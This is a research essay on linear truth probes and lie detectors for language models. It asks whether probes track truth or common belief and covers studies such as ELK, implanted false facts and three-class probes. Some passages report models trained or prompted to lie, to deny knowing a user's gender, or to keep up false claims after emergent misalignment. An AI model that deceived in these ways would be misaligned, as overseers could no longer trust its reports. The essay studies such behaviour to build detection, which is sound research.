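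Early work on truth probes found that they were somewhat more accurate than the model's own answers. Some researchers took the gap as a sign that models "know" the right answer and say something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined it in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are tiny by current standards. They compared each model's answers with those of a linear probe trained on the same kind of question, and took into account how confident each was. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

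- **Confabulation:** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

Only the last would suggest that the model holds a belief it does not express, and the researchers use the word without claiming intent. This kind of disagreement was common in only one of their three datasets, CREAK, a set of factual claims written by crowdworkers. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were 50.4% accurate, no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the result. In the other two datasets, most disagreements arose because the model or the probe had low confidence. The probes' confidence also matched their accuracy better than the model's did, which explained much of their advantage.

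When a probe is right and the model is wrong, this is only weak evidence that the model knew the answer. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-J scored 84.1%, the probe scored 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two scored 90.5%. Adding the model's own answers should not have helped if the probe was simply a more accurate reading of the model's knowledge. The comparison also favoured the probes, which had been trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After further training on correct question–answer pairs, GPT2-XL beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

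Yang and Jia (2025) studied mistakes that a model can recognise in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* For example, a model may answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, but give a different place when asked separately where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers of this kind and let the model continue writing to see whether it would retract them, which it rarely did. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them on questions that combined two conditions, such as a profession and a birthplace, and 15% on questions that asked for a celebrity given a less famous parent. Two other models retracted even fewer.

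Yang and Jia then trained linear probes on correct and incorrect answers from three unrelated question sets and applied them to the model's answers. The probes separated correct from incorrect answers rather poorly, but predicted much better which answers the model would retract. If they had tracked what the model could confirm when asked separately, they should have given "Hillary Clinton" a low score. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure a "momentary belief", which can differ from the knowledge the model shows elsewhere.

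If the probes had simply failed on unfamiliar questions, they probably would not predict retraction. Yang and Jia also intervened on the models by adding or subtracting a difference-in-means direction, computed from correct and incorrect answers, at the last token of an answer. Moving towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, while moving towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero. The direction therefore affects whether a model retracts its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

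The result also reveals a weakness in the filters. A correct reply to a neutral question shows what the model believes in that conversation, but the model may believe something different in another.

### Proving a hidden belief

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a prompt that seems to change a model's belief. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, this difficulty disappeared. They think the original prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was not lying when it called itself Qwen, although a test of its beliefs under a neutral prompt would have indicated that it was. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their lie-inducing prompts, such as those that assign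 a role, might also change the model's beliefs.

Smith and colleagues point out that a model keeping up a lie will also give false answers if researchers question it in the same conversation. So they have to get their evidence from other conversations, where the model may believe something different.

Cooney and colleagues describe this problem as circular. Researchers need examples of lies to test a lie detector, but to show that a statement is a lie, they must show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a kind of lie detection. They can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can expose in at least one setting.

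The researchers trained some of their test models to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", such a model may write "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, which reveals the belief without the user asking about it. On new questions that touched on gender indirectly, the better of the two base models behaved in line with its trained belief 78% of the time. The researchers also discarded the trained models' responses when the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. This made the labels more trustworthy, but it favoured detectors that read the reasoning, and it excluded the lies that would be hardest to catch.

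Widely known facts partly avoid this circularity. One kind of evidence for belief that Cooney and colleagues list is the presumption that a model retains such facts from its original training. That presumption doesn't depend on the model's honesty, so it gives researchers a reason to think that a model believes Paris is in France even when its outputs contradict this. They have no comparable reason to presume that a model does or does not have a hidden goal.

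## Does the probe follow truth or common belief?

Researchers can label widely known facts reliably and have good reason to presume that the model knows them. But for these facts, truth coincides with common belief. Almost everyone believes the true statement "The city of Paris is in France", and almost nobody believes the false statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". A probe trained on such statements could have learned to detect either truth or common belief.

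Marks and Tegmark acknowledge as a limitation that they use only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they can't distinguish truth from closely related properties such as being "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They cite Levinstein and Herrmann for this concern, and in an appendix they add being uncontroversial and being believed by educated people. Each of these properties differs from truth on some statements, but a dataset of simple facts leaves those statements out.

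| Property | A statement on which it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Widely believed | "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" (false, though many people believe it) |
| Believed by educated people | "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" (false, though physicists believed it in 1880) |
| Uncontroversial | "Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor" (true, though many people dispute it) |
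| Verifiable | "Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head" (either this or its negation is true, and nobody can confirm which) |

### Why a perfect score leaves the question open

A probe is trained only on activations and labels. In a simple-fact dataset, the statements labelled "true" are also the ones that people believe, so a probe that detected common belief would match every label. Testing it on more simple facts doesn't help, because truth and common belief agree on those too. So if the activations contain information about common belief, a probe with a perfect score could be detecting either one.

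That proviso is the part of the argument most open to doubt. A linear probe can pick up a property only if the model already represents it along some direction. It is reasonable to expect a language model to represent common belief this way, because it learns to predict text by people who repeat myths as well as facts, and tracking what people believe should improve its predictions. But the model might not do this for every plain statement, or at the layer and token that researchers read.

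Levinstein and Herrmann expect that adding more negated sentences to the training data would produce better probes, but say that their general doubts about training on labelled data would remain. For example, more negated sentences would not separate truth from common belief, because adding "not" to a simple fact reverses both its truth value and whether people believe it.

### The human simulator

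*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general form of the problem, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would end with the diamond gone and the camera altered so that the picture still looks normal. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that picture correctly, but people can't see the tampering in the picture. The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal computation.

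They can train the reporter only on easy cases, where people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's own information about events into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

If the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". On the easy cases they give identical answers, so the data don't favour either one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor already models the situation, and they don't predict that training will produce the human simulator. But they are looking for training methods that work even in the worst case, so a possible failure is enough to count against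 a method. They also point out that labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not.

A truth probe that detects common belief would be a simple human simulator. A linear probe is much less able to become one than the reporter in the vault, which could learn to work out what people would think. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can detect common belief only if the language model has already worked out what people would think. If the model has, keeping the probe simple doesn't prevent it from detecting common belief instead of truth.

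Researchers can't use labels to tell apart two classifiers that agree on every labelled example. They could try to examine the classifiers themselves, which for a linear probe means finding out what its direction represents. But a direction for truth and one for common belief would look the same on simple facts, so researchers still need statements on which truth and common belief differ.

### What decides how a probe scores a misconception?

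A simplified model of an activation shows what such statements would reveal. Suppose that the activation is

x = T·a + B·b + noise

Here T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and B is +1 if people widely believe the statement and −1 if they widely reject it. The vectors a and b are the directions along which the model represents truth and common belief, and their lengths |a| and |b| measure how strongly it represents each. Suppose also that the model correctly represents whether each statement is true, and that half the training statements are true.

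On simple facts, T and B are equal. True statements have an average activation of a + b, and false ones −(a + b). The difference-in-means probe learns the difference, 2(a + b). Halving it doesn't change any classification, so we can take θ = a + b, with a threshold of 0.

A popular misconception has T = −1 and B = +1, so its activation is b − a plus noise. Its average score is

(a + b) · (b − a) = |b|² − |a|²

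The cross terms cancel, so the result holds at any angle between a and b. The probe classifies the misconception as false if the model represents truth more strongly than common belief, and as true if the reverse holds. The training labels don't affect which happens.

For example, suppose a and b are at right angles in two models. In the first, a has length 3 and b has length 1, and in the second the lengths are swapped.

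| Statement | T | B | Score when truth is stronger | Score when common belief is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true fact | +1 | +1 | 10 | 10 |
| Simple false statement | −1 | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Popular misconception | −1 | +1 | −8 | 8 |
| Unpopular truth | +1 | −1 | 8 | −8 |

A probe that follows truth and a probe that follows common belief give exactly the same scores on simple facts. On a test of popular misconceptions and unpopular truths, the truth probe would have an AUROC of 1 and the common-belief probe an AUROC of 0.

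Suppose next that the training data includes some statements about which most people are wrong, and let q be their share among both the true and the false statements. The average for true statements becomes

(1 − q)(a + b) + q(a − b) = a + (1 − 2q)b

The average for false statements is the negative of this, so the probe learns θ = a + (1 − 2q)b. The factor 1 − 2q is the correlation between truth and common belief in the training data. When a and b are at right angles, a misconception now scores (1 − 2q)|b|² − |a|². For the model that represents common belief more strongly, this gives:

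| Share of training statements on which people are wrong | Score of a misconception |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 |
| 10% | 6.2 |
| 25% | 3.5 |
| 40% | 0.8 |
| 50% | −1 |

The score falls below zero only when q exceeds 4/9, or about 44%, so a few well-chosen misconceptions would help a difference-in-means probe very little. They could help logistic regression much more, because it depends mainly on the statements near the boundary. With no noise and no penalty on large weights, one misconception and one unpopular truth would be enough to turn its direction from a + b to a, though noise would increase the number needed.

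Labels that follow popular opinion tilt the probe towards common belief instead. Suppose the dataset consists of simple facts plus some statements that people are wrong about, and its makers mislabel all of the statements in the second group. If the mislabelled statements make up a share m of the statements under each label, the probe learns (1 − 2m)a + b.

Training on many correctly labelled misconceptions would lower the correlation between truth and common belief, but the model may have absorbed some of them. The label "false" would then systematically contradict the model's belief and tilt the probe's direction. Restricting the data to simple facts keeps e, the share of such mismatches, close to zero, but also keeps q at zero. To lower the correlation without raising e, researchers would need misconceptions that the model demonstrably rejects.

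### The check against likely text

Marks and Tegmark did test one rival property, the likelihood of the text. The calculation above also works with likelihood in place of common belief. In a training set with equal numbers of plain and negated city statements, the correlation between truth and likelihood is 0.85 for the plain statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. These average to 0.11, so likelihood should have little effect on the direction if it varies about equally in both halves. The correlations were even stronger for the Spanish vocabulary statements, at 0.95 and −0.89.

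The researchers also trained probes to detect how likely a text is. They had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens, and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages were not factual statements; one was a request for help with a Python program, cut off at an unlikely word. Probes trained on this data were accurate on the plain Spanish statements, where likely text is nearly always true. They did worse than guessing on some other sets, especially those where likely text tends to be false. A probe that does well on both plain and negated statements must be using something besides likelihood.

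In LLaMA-2-70B, the likelihood direction did more than the city direction to make false Spanish statements pass as true. When Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the model's activations for these statements, the likelihood direction scored 0.68 and the city direction 0.58. In LLaMA-2-13B, the likelihood direction scored 0.70 and the city direction 0.77. When they subtracted each direction from true statements in the larger model, the likelihood direction scored only 0.27 and the city direction 0.89. They suggest that the likelihood direction worked as well as it did because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated on the Spanish statements, but they list the result as an open question.

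None of this rules out that the probe follows common belief. People know that "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, whatever probability the model assigns to the wording, so a probe that detected common belief would pass the test.

### Falsehoods that people used to believe

Truth and belief differ on many statements from the history of science. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses such statements to study a model's internals while it plays a historical character. Some of its data also bears on what probes detect when the model isn't playing a character.

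They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 120 statements of each of several kinds:

| Kind | True today? | Would the person have believed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-true | yes | yes |
| Era-believed | no | yes |
| Era-false | no | no |
| Era-disbelieved | yes | no |

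"The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is an era-believed statement for Darwin. The era-false statements cover matching topics, so a difference in score between the two kinds would not just reflect a difference in topic. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and applied the probes to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B.

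Without a persona, the average scores of the era-believed and era-false statements nearly coincide in both models. A separate analysis reports 0.41 for era-true statements, −1.10 for era-believed ones and −0.97 for era-false ones, without naming the model or layer or saying whether a persona was active. If scores are the sum of a constant, a contribution from truth and a contribution from past belief, these three averages determine all three parts:

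constant + truth + belief = 0.41

constant − truth + belief = −1.10

constant − truth − belief = −0.97

The solution is about 0.76 for truth, −0.07 for past belief and −0.28 for the constant. Past belief contributes almost nothing, and its coefficient is negative, whereas it would be positive if the probe followed past belief.

The model seems to have information about what people of the time would have accepted. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained another linear probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction. In the two-feature model, a probe that had learned a + b would have a cosine similarity of 0.32 with b even when truth is three times as strong as belief, and 0.95 when belief is three times as strong. So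 a linear probe can detect past belief, but training on simple facts did not pick it up. However, Claude wrote the two kinds of statement from different instructions, so the second probe may partly have detected other differences between discarded theories and invented falsehoods, such as how they read.

Era-disbelieved statements are true, but people of a character's time would have rejected them, as with germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. Without a persona, they scored 0.24 lower on average than era-true statements. The difference was in this direction for 9 of the 15 characters and was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The topics were not matched, and the scores come from layer 30 of the Llama model. The researchers found that at this layer, a probe trained on plain text ranked simple facts in chat format no better than chance, whereas the same check gave an AUROC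 of 0.92 at layer 56 and 0.99 for Qwen at layer 24. The layer 30 comparison is therefore weak evidence either way.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. They add that a probe trained on plain facts might track something else when applied to plausible-sounding falsehoods. Era-believed statements scored low, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, since a probe that tracked plausibility should have scored them above the era-false ones.

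The larger limitation is that hardly anyone believes in the aether today. Modern textbooks reject it, and other recent writing usually describes it as a mistake. The experiment separates truth from past belief, but a probe that followed present-day belief would also give these statements low scores.

Role-play lowers the scores of era-believed statements less than those of era-false ones, so a persona's beliefs can confound lie detection. An experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely, gives stronger evidence on whether the probes follow common belief. Training Llama-3.3-70B on bad medical advice raised the scores of statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. These scores moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, while scores on neutral topics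 barely moved. When challenged on false claims across all the topics tested, the model stood by 56% of them. The public's view of these atrocities had not changed, so the shift in scores suggests that the probes respond to something about the particular model.

### Falsehoods that researchers implant

Training a model on fabricated evidence allows a more direct test, because researchers can try to change what the model believes while the facts and public opinion stay the same. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with synthetic document finetuning. They generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, mixed them with as many ordinary web pages, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on the result. They implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility, usually one per model:

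| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before it ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Researchers trained logistic regression probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and confirmed that the probes also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple facts. They then gave the probes pairs of answers, one matching a false claim implanted in the model and the other matching the fact it replaced. An implant counted as successful only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. Implants succeeded most of the time in most categories, but not for the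 most egregious falsehoods.

A probe that followed either truth or actual public opinion should have rejected all the implanted claims. This probe instead seems to follow what the model treats as true. The models' behaviour mostly supports this interpretation, as they used the implanted claims in related tasks and usually defended them in debate. The exception, the model trained on a false law of gravity, also fits. It used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

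Even so, the experiment doesn't separate the model's belief about the world from its information about other people's beliefs. If news reports and textbooks all treat 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, they are evidence about both cakes and what bakers think. A model trained on them may represent the claim as both true and widely believed. In the earlier notation, the documents change T and B together, just as simple facts do.

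A high score also may not reflect a settled belief. Slocum and colleagues stated the false claim in the system prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. The probes responded much as they did to the trained models, but the prompted models often abandoned the claim when a second model argued against it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In Qwen3-8B, a false fact in the prompt raised the count well above its level with no fact there. The count did not rise this way in a model trained on documents about that fact, but it still rose for false facts the model had not been trained on.

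The two methods agree for training but seem to conflict for prompting. The studies used different models and different kinds of prompt. Slocum and colleagues chose their prompt to persuade, while Sutradhar and Roger put the fact in a labelled field of the system prompt. A truth probe might also respond to what is true according to the conversation, even when the model would give another answer elsewhere.

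Slocum and colleagues then made the test stricter by looking for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They included the implanted true facts so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

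The researchers do not conclude that the model secretly disbelieved the claims the probes caught. When they broke one of these probes down into simpler features, some features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to what the researchers call "normalness", meaning content that is statistically typical or culturally conservative. The synthetic documents also contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text. So although this probe was trained to separate true from false on data chosen to make that difficult, it relied partly on how conventional a statement sounds, which is closely related to common belief. Its training data included implanted falsehoods, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to probes trained only on simple facts, but it shows that a model can represent conventionality in a form that a linear probe can use.

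### Popular misconceptions

The historical and implanted falsehoods have the same weakness as a test. Most people today would reject them, so a probe that follows present-day belief would classify them the same way as one that follows truth. The two probes would differ only on popular misconceptions and unpopular truths.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, the best-known collection of misconceptions, to measure how much language models repeat human falsehoods. Marks and Tegmark left it out because its questions are intentionally misleading. Both good and bad results on TruthfulQA would be hard to interpret for a probe trained on simple facts, even though it looks like the obvious test.

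If a probe scores a misconception as true, it may be following common belief, or it may be correctly detecting that the model itself represents the misconception as true. If the probe scores it as false, that may be because the misconception is widely known to be one. A myth that millions of people believe can appear in the model's training text mainly in articles that debunk it. Some of TruthfulQA's labels are also debatable. One question is whether the respondent is conscious. Another is which countries work longer hours than Mexico, and the answer can change from year to year.

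Existing methods could remove most of these difficulties. Researchers could question the model repeatedly under neutral prompts and keep only the misconceptions it consistently rejects. They could then match each one with a false statement on the same topic that almost nobody believes, as Sturgeon and colleagues did for earlier eras, and add truths that most people reject. Using the average scores for these groups and for ordinary true facts, researchers could solve the three equations above to estimate the contributions of truth and present-day belief separately. The fourth group would let them check whether it is reasonable to treat the two contributions as additive. Surveys could establish what people believe, so researchers would not have to guess from how often a claim appears in text.

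Such a test would still not rule out one of Marks and Tegmark's rival explanations, that the probe follows the beliefs of educated people. Researchers label a misconception "false" because experts reject it, so a probe that followed expert opinion would match every label. Claims about the aether can separate truth from the opinion of nineteenth-century physicists only because later physicists found that opinion to be wrong. Separating truth from the best current opinion in the same way would require knowing where that opinion is mistaken.

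## Which statements are left out, and how do probes score them?

A careful dataset could include popular misconceptions, because researchers can look up the correct answers. Restricting a dataset to simple, uncontroversial facts also excludes statements that nobody can label reliably, and statements that have reliable labels but that the model has probably never learned. These statements fall into six kinds.

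| Kind | Example | Does it have a truth value? | Do people agree? | Can researchers get a label? | Is the model likely to hold a belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline case of a vague word | A man 178 cm tall is tall | Philosophers disagree | No | Only by choosing a cutoff | Perhaps a weak one |
| Taste or value | Liquorice is tasty | Perhaps only relative to someone's standards | No | Only for a stated person or group | Unclear |
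| Dispute among informed people | One poet composed both the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* | Yes | No | Not one that both sides accept | Perhaps, with limited confidence |
| Settled fact known to experts | Pentobarbital is indicated for the treatment of insomnia | Yes | Experts do | Yes, from a reference work | Depends on the model |
| Something the model never met | The spare key to 12 Elm Street is under the doormat | Yes | Anyone who looks will | Yes | No |
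| Something nobody can yet check | There is life under the ice of Europa | Yes | Most suspend judgement | Not yet | A guess at most |

The facts about pentobarbital and the spare key have dependable labels, but a mismatch between label and belief is likely. The other four kinds lack dependable labels. The kinds also overlap. For example, people who argue about whether Sevastopol is in Ukraine mostly agree about who runs the city but disagree about which standard to apply.

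### Vague words

Most people would say that a 195 cm man is tall and a 160 cm man is not, but many would hesitate over a 178 cm man. Measuring him again would not help, because they already know his height.

Kit Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), holds that a borderline statement is neither true nor false. He considers every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. Suppose any cutoff for "tall" between 175 and 185 cm is acceptable. A man who is 195 cm is tall under all of them, so it is true that he is tall. A man who is 178 cm is tall if the cutoff is 176 but not if it is 183, so the statement that he is tall is neither true nor false. Yet "He is tall or he is not tall" is true of him, because one half is true at every acceptable cutoff.

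In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson argues that "tall" has an exact cutoff and that we can't know where it is. The way people use the word fixes the cutoff, and a slight change in usage would move it. Someone who correctly guesses that 178 cm is above the cutoff could therefore easily have been wrong, so the guess isn't knowledge.

A probe that can only answer "true" or "false" has to give one of those answers to the statement about the man of 178 cm. On Fine's view, both answers are wrong, so if 20% of the statements in a test are borderline, the probe can score at most 80%. On Williamson's view, one answer is right and a probe could score 100%, but nobody could know which answers to the borderline statements are right. If the labellers guess on those statements and are right half the time, a perfect probe's measured score will be only 90%.

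Both views favour a probe that can decline to answer. Under both, it should decline on "He is tall" and "He is not tall" but classify the "or" sentence as true. A failure on the "or" sentence would be hard to interpret, because the smaller Llama model that Long and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on such sentences even when the halves were easy facts.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score close to the threshold is ambiguous, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to separate the two groups. The statement may also be a borderline case of a vague term, and the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

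### Taste, value and dispute

Suppose Ana believes that liquorice is tasty and Ben believes that it isn't. Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) describes cases like this, in which two people believe opposite claims and neither has made a mistake. If the claim were simply true or false, one of them would have to be wrong. Kölbel resolves this by making truth relative to a perspective. Ana would be mistaken only if she believed something that was not true from her own perspective.

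John MacFarlane argues in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) that the truth of a claim about taste depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it, who may not be the person who made it. On this view, an adult who no longer likes fish fingers should take back a childhood claim that they are tasty, even though the child liked them.

"Liquorice is tasty" looks more like an ordinary fact than it is, because it appears to be about the liquorice. "I like liquorice", by contrast, reports the speaker's attitude and is plainly true or false once we know who is speaking.

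On Kölbel's view, researchers could label the sentence for a particular thinker, such as "true for Ana". On MacFarlane's view, the right label depends on who is using the dataset, so two users may need different labels for the same sentence. If Ana and Ben disagree about every food in a test, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 against Ana's answers has an AUROC of 0.3 against Ben's. Training on cities and their countries does not teach a probe to match either person's answers. If the probe classifies "Liquorice is tasty" as true, it might be tracking majority taste, the preferences the model expresses as an assistant, or just the sentence's approving tone.

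Moral claims may not work like this. Moral realists hold that "Slavery is wrong" is true whatever anyone thinks. Researchers can label that sentence easily because nearly everyone now accepts it, but wide agreement does not settle whether moral claims are true in the same sense as claims about geography. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tried truth probes on ethical statements in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026).

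Informed people dispute some of the omitted statements, such as the claim that one poet composed both Homeric epics. The claim is either true or false, so one side is mistaken, though perhaps not careless. Philosophers disagree about how people should respond to such disputes. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), argues that you should give the view of someone you consider equally reliable as much weight as your own. Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), argues that you may keep your position if you have judged the evidence correctly. A probe would find no firm belief about Homer in a model that gave both sides equal weight, but it might find one, possibly a correct one, in a model that had weighed the evidence. A confident score is therefore not necessarily an error, but researchers can't count it as a success until someone settles the dispute.

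### How two-way probes score invented places

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that a two-way probe cannot represent some claims, including contested and underspecified ones. Their experiments, however, use statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", to stand in for facts that a model cannot have learned. Their label "neither" therefore covers statements the model has no knowledge of, rather than vague or disputed ones.

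They built three datasets, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Of the 22,655 statements, 6,252 are about invented things. To name these, they split real names into overlapping groups of letters, usually three at a time, counted how often each group followed another, and generated new names with the same patterns. They then removed any names that already existed. For cities, they started with 500 names, kept 310 after searching a geographical database, and 219 after a web search in which they rejected any name within a letter or two of a real city's.

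The researchers tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their probes was the difference-in-means probe, adjusted for how much activations vary within each group. To allow for no answer, they added conformal prediction, which turns a probe's score into a set of acceptable labels. They set aside about a fifth of the statements for calibration. For each new statement, they checked how well the score fit "true" and how well it fit "false". They dropped a label if its fit was worse than that of about 90% of the calibration scores to their own labels. If exactly one label remained, it was the probe's answer. If both or none remained, the answer counted as "neither".

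With a two-way probe, this method can give a confident answer for a statement unlike anything in the training data. The higher a statement's score, the better it fits the label "true", with no upper limit, and only scores in a band between the true and false groups count as "neither". Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time on average, but only for statements drawn from the same population as the calibration data, which contained no invented places.

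These are the results for the invented-city statements in six of the models. "Chat" marks versions trained further to hold conversations.

| Model | Classified true | Classified false | Classified neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 21% | 48% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, chat | 38% | 59% | 3% |
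| Qwen-2.5-7B, chat | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The same probes classified about 90% of the real city statements correctly. They usually labeled statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence, but which label they assigned depended on the model. The two versions of Gemma-2-9B produced nearly opposite results.

Some of these answers are defensible. Under Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions (1905), a statement about a city that doesn't exist is false, since it implies that the city exists. P. F. Strawson replied in *On Referring* (1950) that the question of truth does not arise when there is nothing to refer to. By Russell's theory, a probe would be right to answer "false" to "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "true" to the same sentence with "not", read as a denial of the whole claim. Half of the invented-city statements contain "not", so such a probe would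 classify 50% of them as true, but the figures were 4% for Gemma-7B and 79% for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

The models don't account for all of the probes' errors. When given the statements as multiple-choice questions, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B chose a "neither" option for 71% of those about invented cities. The probe on the same model classified only 3% of them as neither.

### Why one direction is not enough

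A probe can separate true from false statements well and still misjudge invented ones. As a simplified example, suppose an activation has two numbers, which average (3, 0) for true statements, (−3, 0) for false ones, and (3, −6) for statements about invented places. The difference-in-means probe uses the direction (3, 0) − (−3, 0) = (6, 0), so it ignores the second number, where the averages for true statements and statements about invented places differ.

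Now suppose researchers instead build three detectors, one for each group, by taking that group's average and subtracting the average of the other two groups. The truth detector uses the direction (3, 3), the falsehood detector uses (−6, 3) and the "neither" detector uses (3, −6).

| Statement | Two-way score | Truth detector | Falsehood detector | "Neither" detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 18 | 9 | −18 | 9 |
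| False | −18 | −9 | 18 | −9 |
| Invented place | 18 | −9 | −36 | 45 |

The two-way probe gives invented places the same score as true statements. Each detector gives its own kind the highest score.

The example also shows why detector directions that are not exact opposites are weak evidence that a model encodes truth and falsehood asymmetrically. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad drew that conclusion after finding that the directions of their truth and falsehood detectors were not exact opposites. In the example, the true and false statements are placed symmetrically, at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), but the two detectors' directions have a cosine similarity of about −0.32, where exact opposites would have −1. The directions are not opposite only because each detector must also exclude the invented places. We would expect the same result whenever "neither" statements have a location of their own.

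### How the three-class probe works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), which reads every token of a statement instead of only the last. One reason is that text after a claim can cause a last-token probe to misclassify it. When a question followed a false statement, the difference-in-means probe gave a score of 0.39 (false) at the statement's full stop and 0.95 (true) at the question mark.

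Reading every token creates a problem for training. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words before "Latvia" can't show whether the statement is true, but the label applies to the whole sentence. The probe therefore has to learn which tokens matter. Training the truth detector takes three stages:

1. **Find promising tokens.** A support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap, is trained on whole statements. Every token of a statement that isn't true should score −1 or lower. For a true statement, only the average over its tokens has to reach a target, which is set as if one token scored +1 and the rest −1. For a statement with L tokens, the target is (2 − L)/L, or −0.75 for eight tokens. The classifier may break these rules at a cost.
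2. **Relabel the tokens.** The tokens of true statements with the highest scores are marked positive, provided that they belong to the part that completes the claim ("Latvia."). All other tokens are marked negative. The researchers choose in advance what share of tokens to treat as high-scoring.
3. **Train again.** An ordinary support vector machine learns from the individual tokens with their new labels.

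The detectors for falsehood and "neither" go through the same stages. The probe then rescales the three scores and converts them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. For example, rescaled scores of 1 for true, 0 for false and 2 for neither become probabilities of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

Conformal prediction then measures how badly each label fits:

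misfit = (1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)) / 2

In the example, the misfit is 0.29 for "neither", 0.71 for "true" and 0.79 for "false". As before, the method keeps the labels whose misfit is low enough compared with the calibration statements. The probe answers if exactly one label remains and otherwise abstains. Unlike the two-way probes, it separates abstaining from answering "neither".

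### How accurate is it?

The three-class probe classified between 94% and 100% of the invented statements as "neither" in every combination of model and dataset. The researchers summarise its overall performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. These are averages over the 16 models when the probe has to answer every time:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
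|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

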